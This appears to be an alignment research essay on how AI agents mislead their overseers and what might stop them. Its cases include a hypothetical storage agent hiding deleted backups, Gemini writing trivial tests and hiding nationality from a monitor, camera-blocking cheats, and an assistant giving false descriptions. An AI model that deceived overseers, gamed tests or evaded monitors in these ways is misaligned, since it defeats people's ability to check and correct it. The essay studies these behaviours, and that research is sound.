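In the software examples, the agent benefits from hiding an error because the evaluator judges one log at a time. Lang and colleagues also consider an evaluator who knows the agent's entire policy, understands how its world works and reasons perfectly. For her, apparent and real value are always equal.

The CUDA case with good odds shows why. If she knows that the agent always attempts the installation and hides any error, a log without CUDA can only mean a hidden failure, so she values that run at −5, its real value. Half the runs succeed, and she values those at 11. She therefore values the policy at 3 on average, which is also its real value. Logging errors is worth 3.5, so she would choose that.

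Lang and colleagues rightly call this case unrealistic, since nobody can work out a neural network's policy from its weights. But developers could get part of the benefit by having people judge a large sample of runs together, along with what actually happened in each. A supervisor who learned that 48 of last year's 50 quiet weeks had involved deleted backups would be more suspicious of the next quiet report. The sample has to be representative, so this works badly if the agent can detect which runs people will examine. The policy also changes during training, so last month's sample may not reflect the agent's current behaviour.

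### Fresh tests on people

Unless developers remove the agent's incentive to influence beliefs, their most dependable check is probably to test people whose answers weren't used in training, with questions the agent couldn't have prepared for. If a simulated supervisor's error is 0.2 after a report and real people's error is 0.8, developers learn that their measure captures only a quarter of people's actual error.

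Using new evaluators is not enough. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had never seen the trained models before, and the models still misled them. The researchers knew this only because they had the correct answers from another source. A fresh test of the storage supervisor also needs facts from outside the agent's report, such as the deletion log or the result of a trial on dummy files. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on full information. They would also like evaluators to be able to question the agent, but its answers would be useful only with some solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

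Developers could use these expensive tests in the penalty by auditing runs at random. Suppose they audit one run in 100, measure the whole belief error in that run, and multiply the usual weight of 12.5 by 100. The misleading act with an error of 0.8 then has an expected penalty of $0.01\times1{,}250\times0.8=10$, which cancels its gain. A slightly higher weight would deter it. The useful act with an error of 0.3 has an expected penalty of 3.75, compared with 15 when developers raised $\lambda$ to 50.

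Rare audits with large penalties make the reward noisy. An audited run that contains the misleading act loses 1,000 units of reward while 99 others lose nothing, so the agent learns slowly. The agent must also be unable to recognise an audit. It can learn to pass any test that feeds back into training, so developers need to keep some people and questions out of training.

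## Removing the incentive to influence beliefs

An understanding penalty leaves the agent with something to gain from its supervisor's mistakes and then penalises it for them. The main alternative is to train the agent so that it gains nothing by changing what she believes. Soares and colleagues asked for roughly this in 2015, and researchers have since built it for small problems. One large practical advantage is that nobody needs to know the agent's true aim to score the supervisor's beliefs about it.

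### Games as diagrams

The work relies on structural causal games. These extend causal influence diagrams, which Friedl and colleagues used, to cases with several agents. Some nodes are chance variables, which no agent controls, and others are agents' decisions or utilities (payoffs). An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. *Discovering Agents* (2022) and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) give formal versions. Agents choose policies for their decisions, and these policies are usually assumed to form a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

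In the storage case, one route runs from the agent's report to the supervisor's decision to let it continue, and from there to the money saved. A route like this, from an agent's decision through some variable to its utility, gives the agent a possible reason to control that variable, which researchers call a control incentive. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that a diagram can show that such an incentive is possible, but not that a particular agent has it or acts on it.

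### Belief, intention and deception

Ward, Everitt and colleagues used these games in 2023 to define belief, intention and deception by how agents behave. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definitions and test them. Let $\phi$ be a statement such as "the files are duplicates". Let $D^T$ be the decision of an agent $T$, and let $D^T_{\phi}$ and $D^T_{\neg\phi}$ be what $T$ would decide after observing that $\phi$ was true or false. Then

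$$T\text{ believes }\phi\quad\text{if}\quad D^T=D^T_{\phi}\ \text{ and }\ D^T_{\phi}\neq D^T_{\neg\phi}$$

$T$ acts as if it had seen that $\phi$ was true, and would have acted differently if it had seen that $\phi$ was false.

An agent intends an outcome if a guarantee of that outcome would make some other policy at least as good for it. Let $\pi$ be the policy it chose, $\hat\pi$ the alternative, and $U_{O_\pi}$ its utility when the outcome $O$ is fixed at whatever it would have been under $\pi$:

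$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{O_\pi}\big]$$

$O$ must also contain nothing unnecessary, which excludes side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance and also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he wouldn't light the fire if the money were guaranteed. Destroying the car was a side effect, since he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

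Finally, $S$ deceives $T$ about $\phi$ if $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision, $T$ believes $\phi$, $\phi$ is false, and $S$ doesn't believe $\phi$:

$$(S\text{ intends }D^T)\ \wedge\ (T\text{ believes }\phi)\ \wedge\ \neg\phi\ \wedge\ \neg(S\text{ believes }\phi)$$

By this definition, the storage agent can deceive its supervisor by saying nothing. Suppose it knows she would forbid the deletion. Deleting quietly earns 100 and announcing the deletion earns 0, but announcing it would also earn 100 if her approval were guaranteed. The agent is therefore silent to get her approval, while she wrongly believes it is removing duplicates.

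However, the definition of belief has a gap. If the supervisor would let the agent continue this week no matter what it planned to do with the audit records, she counts as having no belief about those plans. The definition misses many mistakes about an agent's aim in this way, because they don't affect any decision until it is too late.

Ward and colleagues also offer a way to test for intention without access to the agent's goals, by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. When a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, it told them to call for help and not treat themselves, but it recommended the aspirin once the user added that an ambulance was on its way. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get them an ambulance. But the test can also give implausible results. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive,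 but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read naively, this means GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how. Presumably the extra sentence just made the request look more suspicious.

### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues' first game has a signaller who is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller knows its type and chooses to defend or retreat. The other player sees only that choice and decides whether to attack, earning 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. The signaller gets 2 if it isn't attacked, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

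The other player's best policy is to attack only those who retreat. The signaller then earns:

| Signaller | Defends and isn't attacked | Retreats and is attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 |
| Weak | 2 | 1 |

So a weak signaller does better by bluffing. Always defending earns 2.9 on average, compared with 2.8 for an honest policy. The other player still spares everyone who defends, because doing so is right 90 per cent of the time.

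The bluff meets every part of the definition of deception. The other player would have attacked a signaller it saw was weak, but it acts as if it had seen a strong one, so it holds a false belief that the signaller doesn't share. If the other player were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and collect 3, so its reason for bluffing is to avoid the attack.

Removing the arrow from the signaller's move to the other player's decision means that an attack comes with a fixed probability $q$ whatever the signaller does. A weak signaller then earns $1+2(1-q)$ by retreating and $2(1-q)$ by defending. Retreating is better by 1 for every value of $q$, so training produces an honest signaller. In the real game, this signaller retreats when it is weak, gets attacked and earns 1. It never learned to bluff because bluffing had no advantage in training.

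### Path-specific objectives

The general version of this method comes from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They designed it for what they call delicate parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A path-specific objective ignores any reward that the agent gains by way of the delicate part. To build one, developers

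1. draw the causal diagram and mark the delicate variables, $Z$
2. delete every route from the agent's action $a$ to $Z$
3. choose a default action $\bar a$ and estimate $Z_{\bar a}$, the value that $Z$ would have had under it
4. score each action by the reward it would earn with $Z$ held at that value, which is $U(a,Z_{\bar a})$ instead of the usual $U(a,Z_a)$
5. train the agent on that score, then let it act in the real world, where its actions do affect $Z$.

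In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes them into a river. Under a path-specific objective, the score is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path and would have no reason to pull them out.

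Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. Because the new objective removes the path through another player's decision, an agent that is optimal for that objective can't deceive that player in the formal sense, but it can still leave them with a false belief as a side effect.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt saw such side effects in a simulation of a recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. They assumed that users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. Ordinary training gradually shifted people's preferences. A path-specific objective slowed the shift without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations shifted preferences somewhat. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning it is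 unlikely to come to harm when nobody is trying to influence it.

The supervisor's beliefs about the storage agent aren't stable in this sense, because she assumed without any encouragement that it was removing duplicates. Suppose the developers treat her approval as delicate and hold it at "carry on". Deleting the backups then scores 100 and removing duplicates scores 60, whatever the agent writes in its report. The agent has no reason to lie to her, but it still deletes the backups, and it will skip any announcement that takes effort. An understanding penalty with $\lambda$ above 40 would have made it remove duplicates instead.

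Step 3 is also difficult. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt would ideally simulate what happens under a default policy that developers trust. Failing that, developers can use a rule for how $Z$ normally changes, or freeze it at its starting value. Over several steps, developers can't measure the effect from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or further assumptions. The researchers acknowledge that beliefs are particularly hard to observe.

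### When the agent's job is to inform someone

Trying to remove the incentive to influence beliefs fails completely in Sahbane and colleagues' second game. The signaller sees a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and sends a signal to another player, who bets on the number. The signaller earns something when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can earn more if the other player bets on the next number up (or on 0, if the true number is 2). The signaller profits most by signalling honestly nine times in ten and lying the rest of the time, and the other player still does best by trusting the signal.

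The signaller can earn reward only by influencing the bet. Once the developers stop rewarding that influence, every policy scores the same, so the signaller learns nothing and its signals are useless. The other player has to guess and is right a third of the time, which makes this signaller less helpful than the one that lied.

Sahbane and colleagues' own solution, shielding, still lets a system gain by influencing beliefs but rejects deceptive policies. Training begins with a policy known to be safe. Whenever training finds a policy that earns more reward, a program checks whether it meets the definition of deception in any possible situation. If the policy never deceives, it becomes the one that later policies must improve on. Otherwise, the program rejects it.

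| Method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive; highest reward | Deceptive; highest reward |
| Path-specific objective | Honest; best honest reward | Not deceptive; learns nothing |
| Shielding | Honest; best honest reward | Honest; best honest reward |

Sahbane and colleagues conclude that shielding tends to earn more, but it did so in only one of their two games and tied in the other. Both games last a single step, and the other player's policy never changes. The betting game has only six situations to check, whereas a real conversation has too many to check. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from, and nobody knows whether it reliably reaches a good one in larger problems. The program checks for deception about only one chosen statement, so the agent could deceive people about anything else.

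Still, the betting game exposes a serious problem for anyone who wants people to understand an AI system. An agent with nothing to gain from changing beliefs has nothing to gain from correcting them either. (Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, has argued that explaining something requires caring about the result.)

*The Veto Variable* suggests what a narrower cut might look like. It distinguishes trust, where people veto an agent less often because they accurately observe its good conduct, from capture, where the agent controls what they observe. In its diagram, capture requires an arrow from the agent's policy to the person's observation that bypasses the agent's conduct. For the storage agent, removing that arrow might mean giving the supervisor a deletion log that the agent can't edit. This would help her understand its method. But a written report fits the diagram badly, because writing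 it is part of the agent's conduct and the report itself is what she observes.

### Rewarding steps that an overseer endorses in advance

A less drastic method keeps the overseer's opinion in the reward but makes the agent short-sighted. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call it myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that come after it. MONA credits step $i$ only with

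$$r^I_i+r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. She makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

Suppose the storage agent could move the backups into a folder called "duplicates" one week and delete the folder the next. The supervisor would approve the deletion, so ordinary training would also reward the earlier move for making the deletion possible. MONA rewards the move only for the value she sees in it at the time, which is none. This prevents the trick even if she would never have spotted it.

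Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model. In one task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for correct tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. It then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less of the reward used in training but did better on proper tests that the researchers had kept back.

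Their loan experiment is more relevant to an understanding penalty. The model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only its summary, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The reward was 1 for a right answer and -1 for a wrong one, so a model that didn't use nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$. The model given ordinary training scored above that limit and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe English applicants' finances more negatively than those of otherwise identical Welsh applicants, and to base its decision on the tone. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

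In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and ordinary training still taught it to hide nationality in the tone. They suspect the model was reluctant to discuss nationality before this training. So a model can conceal how it makes decisions even when it has an incentive to reveal this, and removing a bad incentive won't necessarily stop the concealment.

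The third test was a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole but could block a camera and score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed from the released data that ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of runs, while MONA led to no cheating and to the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent. That version used perfect approval, computed from an ideal policy. Heath replaced it with approval from simple classifiers trained on examples. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. As Heath points out, an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat. Training was also short, at 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original, and most set-ups had only one run.

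The results depend heavily on how the approval is produced. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues based it on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden nationality signals came back. Approval also has to reflect how good a step seems beforehand, so they doubt that MONA could have found the most famous move of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which experts first took for a blunder. They intend MONA for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for present ones.

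*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers the same incentive over longer periods. In its toy model, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and would always choose the hard one if left alone. An adviser that earns approval can gradually make the person more reliant on it through messages that are each acceptable. If the adviser's influence reaches $\varepsilon$, the person can be sure of getting only $1-\varepsilon$ per round. Gaining influence requires a sacrifice from the adviser now and benefits it later, so a sufficiently short-sighted adviser won't seek it. But short-sightedness doesn't help if the adviser can gain influence without any sacrifice.

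*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) goes further and proposes training a predictor on a fixed dataset, without feeding anything that happens after its release back into training, so steering people earns it no reward. The proposal seems well suited to a system that answers questions about the world, but it wouldn't work for a storage agent that has to learn from its supervisor's reactions.

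### Approval without understanding

Nothing in MONA's formula measures whether the overseer understands a plan, although David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the feedback rewards plans that people understand and doesn't reward plans they don't. An overseer can approve a step because she has misread it. For example, she might approve "remove stale snapshots" because she thinks that snapshots are duplicates. She can also approve a step because somebody else recommends it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of an overseer who relies on a prediction market. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score, and she would then reward the trick without knowing about it.

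According to the researchers' theorem, a MONA agent has no reason to influence later states or rewards, but it still has a reason to influence the approval of its current step. MONA doesn't stop an agent from misleading its overseer within a single step, for instance by telling her what she wants to hear. Letting the agent explain each step before she judges it may make this more likely. The researchers recommend making steps small enough to evaluate accurately. For the storage agent, a week's work is too large a step because the supervisor could miss the backups among thousands of other files, but she can't approve thousands of deletions one by one.

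The agent also might not be as short-sighted as its training. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah point out that an agent might have learned goals that differ from its reward, and might take a step now that commits it to pursuing them later.

One commenter on that post suggested telling human raters to value understandability as well as progress, so that a correct leap they couldn't follow would score worse than several smaller steps they could. This would bring MONA much closer to an understanding penalty. It would also make the reward depend on whether raters feel they understand, and people are bad at judging their own understanding.

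## Telling explanation from manipulation

An agent that earns more when its supervisor has accurate beliefs may explain things to her, but it may also find that flattery or nagging works just as well and takes less effort. Suppose the storage agent wants to move the company's customer database to a cheaper system over a weekend. It has rehearsed the migration 20 times on copies of the data, and two rehearsals failed. A real failure would lose a day's orders. A slower migration would avoid that risk but save less money. The supervisor thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of failure, when the rehearsals suggest about 10 per cent. The agent can bring her down to 10 per cent in any of these ways:

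- It explains what happened in the rehearsals, what a failure would cost and how the slower migration would work.
- It says that 18 of 20 rehearsals succeeded, and doesn't mention the lost orders or the slower migration.
- It tells her that someone with her experience will see that the risk is about one in ten.
- It sends her the 10 per cent figure every hour until she stops arguing.

A penalty on her error about the risk would fall by the same amount in each case. Developers who want only the explanation need a criterion that separates it from the selective message, the flattery and the nagging, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It adds that some philosophers doubt anyone can define it.

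### Truth, openness and reasons

Truth is the easiest criterion to check, but every statement in all four messages could be true. Even the order of the figures can matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 per cent of patients survive it than when told that 10 per cent die. The agent has to put either the successes or the failures first, and some philosophers argue that deliberately choosing a framing isn't manipulative when some framing is unavoidable. The encyclopedia counters with the example of a man on a crowded subway train who can't avoid bumping into people and uses this as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the door. The agent likewise can't avoid choosing an order, but that doesn't excuse choosing whichever order is most likely to get her approval.

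A truth test would also blame an agent that relied in good faith on a faulty log.

A test of openness catches more cases of manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whose account the encyclopedia calls especially influential, define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers the selective message, since the supervisor doesn't know that there is a slower migration, but not the hourly messages, which she can hardly miss. The encyclopedia makes the same objection using guilt trips and peer pressure. Some philosophers reply that only the intention has to be hidden, but the agent could announce that it wants her approval and will keep writing until it gets it. Openness is still worth requiring because an honest agent can easily comply, and a supervisor who knows that savings drive the agent's recommendations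 has a reason to ask what it left out.

Another approach is to ask whether the agent engages her reasoning or bypasses it, but very few tactics bypass reasoning completely. The selective message works because she reasons sensibly from 18 successes in 20. Philosophers have used the example of a politician who drops biblical phrases into speeches so that religious voters will think the politician is like them. The voters draw a reasonable inference from a misleading clue.

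The trickery account handles such cases better. As *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes it, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator believes are the norms of belief, desire or emotion. An agent that hides the slower migration is trying to get the supervisor to decide without evidence it knows she should consider. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails where it matters most. The account is also awkward to apply to an AI system because it depends on what the manipulator thinks good reasoning is, which developers would find at least as hard to establish as the system's aim.

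Developers also can't simply ban appeals to emotion. The encyclopedia points out that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if that person is planning something seriously immoral. If the supervisor wanted to skip the backup before the migration, the agent could fairly remind her that customers might lose records they can't replace. The reminder would probably make her feel guilty, but she should feel guilty about taking that risk.

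### Judging by where she ends up

Developers could not reliably detect manipulation by asking instead whether the supervisor is later glad of the agent's influence. The migration will succeed about nine times in ten, and she will then be glad she approved it, however the agent persuaded her. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) gives the extreme case of brainwashed people, who are by definition happy with the result. Byrnes thinks people should judge the influence beforehand.

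One commenter on the post pointed out that people sometimes agree in advance to let others influence them, for example when they hire a therapist or a life coach. Another replied that plenty of those people later feel manipulated. A third suggested asking whether people trust the process that would change their mind. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would want more after trying it, because they don't accept that way of coming to want something. The supervisor could similarly tell the agent that rehearsal results are allowed to change her mind and hourly messages are not. This rule is sensible, but it only covers tactics she has thought of.

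A more ambitious standard is what she would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. By this standard, an agent advises her if it moves her towards that conclusion and manipulates her if it moves her away. The standard is clear enough for the chance of failure, because with unlimited time she could read every log. But the flattery and the nagging also move her towards 10 per cent, so they count as advice.

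The standard is much less clear for her values, such as how much she should mind losing a day's orders if it saves the company money. Byrnes questions whether reflection on such matters leads to a definite answer and whether people would like the answer if it did, and knows of no way to train an agent to aim for it.

*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) illustrates the same problem with an invented valet. An ageing billionaire is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks the valet for the family photograph albums. The valet can change the will just by choosing which photographs go on top. It seems clear that he should offer a representative selection. His duty is harder to define if the billionaire wants to leave the money to a good charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes one good. The valet could steer him towards health, animals or low administrative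 costs, all of which fit his vague values. Armstrong thinks an AI could learn to avoid obvious tricks and threats. But if it could convince anyone of anything in an hour's pleasant conversation, a list of forbidden tactics would be pointless. Developers would have to compare the views people end up with against an ideal, and they would first have to work out what people really value.

One commenter on Byrnes's post described a proposal from the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge that tries to avoid choosing a single ideal. The AI would consider the future versions of a person that might result from each of its possible actions, and act only if those versions, taken together, approved. If an advertisement were so persuasive that anyone who saw it wanted a world full of paperclips, the versions of the person who never saw it would outvote those who did. Versions of the supervisor who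 received the full explanation could likewise object to the selective message. But they would need an AI that answered honestly about what happened in the other cases, so the proposal depends on solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### Comparing her values with inaction

In 2024, Max Harms proposed a formula that uses inaction as its standard. It was part of an attempt to define corrigibility mathematically, as a goal of keeping a person in control.

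Harms begins with power, meaning how far the world responds to what someone does. Let $v$ be a person's values, written as a function that scores outcomes, and $v'$ some other values that she might have had. Then

$$\text{local power}=\mathbb{E}[v(d)]-\mathbb{E}[v(d')]$$

Here $d$ is the outcome of the action she takes because of $v$, and $d'$ is the outcome of the action she would have taken because of $v'$. Both outcomes are scored by her real values. In both cases, everything that responds to her values directly, rather than through her actions, responds to $v'$, so the outcomes differ only because of her action.

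Harms's example is a queen who gives pizza a value of 80, cake 10 and broccoli −50. She orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent of the time, and her servants bring what she ordered 70 per cent of the time. Her meals are worth 44.5 on average, compared with 13.3 if she had ordered according to random values. Her power is the difference, about 31. With perfectly obedient servants it rises to about 57. If the servants read her body language and always bring her favourite whatever she orders, her power falls to zero. An agent that works out what its supervisor wants and ignores her instructions would likewise give her no power.

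Empowerment is the increase in power, averaged over the situations that might arise, compared with what she would have if the agent did nothing. An agent could raise it by changing her values, so Harms multiplies it by a measure of how far her values stay the same:

$$\text{corrigibility}(\pi)=\text{empowerment}(\pi)\times\text{sim}\big(P(V\mid\pi),\,P(V\mid\pi_0)\big)$$

$P(V\mid\pi)$ is the probability of each set of values she might have if the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing. The similarity is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Harms builds a measure of manipulation from the same parts:

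$$\text{manipulation}(\pi)=\frac{1+\max\big(0,-\text{empowerment}(\pi)\big)}{\text{sim}\big(P(V\mid\pi),\,P(V\mid\pi_0)\big)}-1$$

Suppose a frank talk about what customers would lose raises the supervisor's power by 10, but also makes her care more about customers and lowers the similarity to 0.8. A curt message raises her power by 9 and doesn't change her values. The agent sends the message, because it scores 9 for corrigibility and the talk scores 8. The talk also scores 0.25 for manipulation, even though it leaves her more powerful and she might be grateful for it.

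Harms admitted at the time that the formula discourages an AI from helping people revise their values in ways they would endorse, even by discussing the history of philosophy. Harms used it for lack of anything better, and has since added a warning that the formalism is critically flawed.

It also stops the agent from protecting people. If a salesman would talk the supervisor out of caring about customers while the agent did nothing, the agent scores best when she ends up with the values the salesman would have given her. Harms agreed when a reader raised this, and added that such an AI might manipulate people on someone else's behalf. Harms suggested asking instead what she would value if the agent froze for only a moment, which would at least leave it free to defend her when she asked.

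Byrnes at first thought that Harms had understated how bad the formula was, because even a plain fact can change what someone wants. Harms replied that the formula protects what people ultimately value, not their plans. Harms had once planned to drive home through a small town, but took a detour after learning that an accident had closed the road. The news changed the plan without changing any values. Harms's formula would let an AI tell someone that a shop is closed, but would discourage it from telling harrowing stories about pigs that made someone care more about the animals. Byrnes then accepted that this criticism of the formula might be overstated, but still saw no way to give such an abstract goal to the brain-like AI systems that Byrnes studies.

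Harms's distinction is an improvement. The supervisor's opinion of the migration is a plan, so the agent could tell her about the lost orders without penalty. But people rarely separate their plans from what they care about. If she cares little about customers because she thinks they can easily reorder, correcting her may change how much she cares.

### Free will, and caring what the listener believes

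Byrnes suspects that manipulation has no precise definition, or at least none that would help to align AI. Wants have causes, including hunger, upbringing and other people, but people tend to treat someone's wants as the starting point of their actions. If Bob lies about what a button does and somebody else presses it, it feels as though the press came from Bob's will. An AI that could trace all the causes of a person's wants would have less and less use for the distinction between influences that leave the person's will intact and those that override it.

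Byrnes adds that whether people call influence "counsel" or "manipulation" depends partly on whether they approve of it. Self-help writers, for example, promise to teach readers how to influence people, never how to manipulate them. An AI with a strong aim of its own might therefore gradually change what people want while regarding everything it did as helpful advice.

Several commenters thought that this rejected too much. One defined deception without mentioning free will, as saying something false or incomplete that predictably gives another party a false belief, which that party then acts on in a way that serves the speaker. Byrnes answered that the discussion of free will was meant only to make readers take seriously the possibility that no definition exists. The commenter's definition seems sound but limited. It covers the selective message about the migration, but not the nagging,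 or an agent that changes what the supervisor cares about using only facts.

Another commenter argued that people can use judgement to tell explanation from manipulation, even if no theory defines the difference. They could instruct an obedient AI not to influence them in any way they would consider manipulative, and to report doubtful cases. A sceptic imagined that this AI also wanted a future full of pink ponies. It would search for whatever produced the most ponies without seeming manipulative to the person during the conversation, and that person might end up agreeing to things that would have horrified them beforehand. The commenter thought that an AI that sincerely wanted to follow the instruction wouldn't search that way. So the dispute is mostly about whether the AI has a second aim and how strong it is.

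Byrnes's other argument is a bigger problem for an understanding penalty. One natural way to prevent manipulation is to make the AI indifferent to what people end up wanting, which is also the idea behind path-specific objectives. Byrnes thinks this matches people's intuitions well but would make the AI useless for its most important job, discovering unfamiliar things and explaining them. Good teachers notice where someone is confused and try new explanations until the confusion clears. They are steering the listener towards a particular belief and, because beliefs and desires affect each other, partly steering desires too. Byrnes makes this claim about future brain-like AI and takes no position on language models.

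Sahbane and colleagues' betting game supports Byrnes, since the signaller became useless once it gained nothing by influencing the other player.

A commenter on the post suggested a compromise in which the AI would try to make people fully understand its evidence and arguments, without trying to affect their conclusion. This seems to be the most useful criterion for training. Developers could score the storage agent on whether the supervisor can say why two rehearsals failed, what damage a failure would do and what the alternative is, and give it the same score whether she approved the migration or refused. This rules out nagging her for approval, but somebody still has to choose which arguments she should understand, and leaving out the slower migration would favour approval. Sincerely wanting people to understand isn't a safeguard either, because conspiracy theorists want that too, as another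 commenter observed.

### Asking the system what it is trying to achieve

Christiano gave a more practical answer in a 2018 comment on Armstrong's post. Suppose an AI is talking to him to make him value something, and he asks what it is trying to achieve. If it tells him, he can say he doesn't want this and it will stop. If it lies, it has failed in a much more blatant way. He can then ask related questions, and the AI will have to keep all its answers consistent. Christiano hoped that such questioning would turn a blurry distinction into a clear one, because the AI would either be behaving acceptably or be constructing an elaborate set of lies.

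In the migration case, the supervisor could ask why the agent didn't mention a slower method. The agent would then have to admit that it wanted her approval or invent a reason that her next question might expose as false.

Wei Dai, another commenter, described an AI that would pass this test and still mislead. It honestly thinks Christiano should reconsider one of his values, and it offers to present the arguments on both sides. But its understanding of moral philosophy is biased, and in making the arguments easy to follow, it also makes them very convincing. Christiano could ask any number of questions, get honest answers and still end up convinced of something wrong. Christiano replied that people who reflect on their own make moral mistakes too, and that he was aiming for an AI that tries to help in the way people want, which might include being cautious about changing their values. Dai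 still worried that small errors would accumulate, since an AI that changes what people want also changes the standard they use to correct it.

Armstrong objected that true answers can easily mislead. If asked what he is trying to achieve, the valet could truthfully say that he is helping his employer write his will. The storage agent could also truthfully say that it is giving the supervisor what she needs to decide about the migration.

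Christiano's test has the advantage of not requiring a definition of manipulation. It works best on an agent that is honest but has misjudged what people want from it. Against a capable agent that is willing to mislead, the test is only as good as the supervisor's ability to check the agent's answers. The difficulty of checking answers is also what makes eliciting latent knowledge so hard.

### Limiting the penalty to the system's own aims

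The worst of these problems concern what people ought to value, and an understanding penalty doesn't have to cover that. Developers could limit it to questions about the agent's aims and methods, such as whether the agent would have recommended the migration if half the rehearsals had failed, or whether it left out the slower method because that method saves less. The answers to these questions don't depend on what the supervisor should think about customers and money. Developers could find some of them by running the agent again with altered rehearsal results.

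This limit avoids much of Byrnes's objection. The agent can care a lot about whether the supervisor understands it without caring what she wants for the company, and nobody has to work out what she would value after infinite reflection. An accurate view of the agent's aim also helps protect her from being misled by its other messages. If she knows that it puts savings ahead of customers' orders, she will treat "18 of 20 rehearsals succeeded" as skeptically as people treat a sales pitch.

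Flattery and nagging would still score as well as an explanation. The penalty also doesn't stop the agent from changing her preferences. After a year of cheerful reports that mention customers only as a cost, she might know that the agent would risk their orders to save money and no longer mind, so her belief error would be zero. The penalty wouldn't have rewarded the agent for changing what she wants, but the task reward might have, because she now approves more of its plans.

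A separate penalty on tactics could help with the flattery and the nagging. When Wei and colleagues penalised manipulative tactics in simulated trials, coercion fell more easily than distortion. A penalty on belief error measures distortion about anything on the list but does not measure coercion. Using both penalties seems sensible, although Wei and colleagues didn't test the combination.

Limiting the questions makes the answers easier to mark, but it does not reduce an agent's incentive, which Soares and colleagues described, to hide its aims from people who could change them.

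### When a well-meaning assistant withholds information

An AI system can omit information without bad intent, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) proved in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They studied assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant share the same reward, but only the person knows at the start what that reward is. In their version, each may also see only part of what is going on.

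The assistant interferes with the person's observations if it gives her a less informative signal than another action with the same effects would have given her. One signal is less informative than another if somebody could produce it from the other without knowing anything else, for example by crossing items off a list. Emmons and colleagues found three reasons why an assistant with no selfish aims might interfere in this way.

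An AI assistant may hide information from a person because it has no other way to share what it knows. In one example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of the graphics-chip package CUDA. The assistant can see which versions are compatible with her other software but can't send her a message. Its best policy is to delete the incompatible versions from the list, so that whichever one she picks will work.

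The assistant may also want to find out what she prefers. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that both suit ordinary processing, and the assistant will later have to choose for her between one of that kind and one built for graphics. It can falsely describe one of the two computers as built for graphics and see which she picks. This is a much less comfortable example, because she decides based on a false description.

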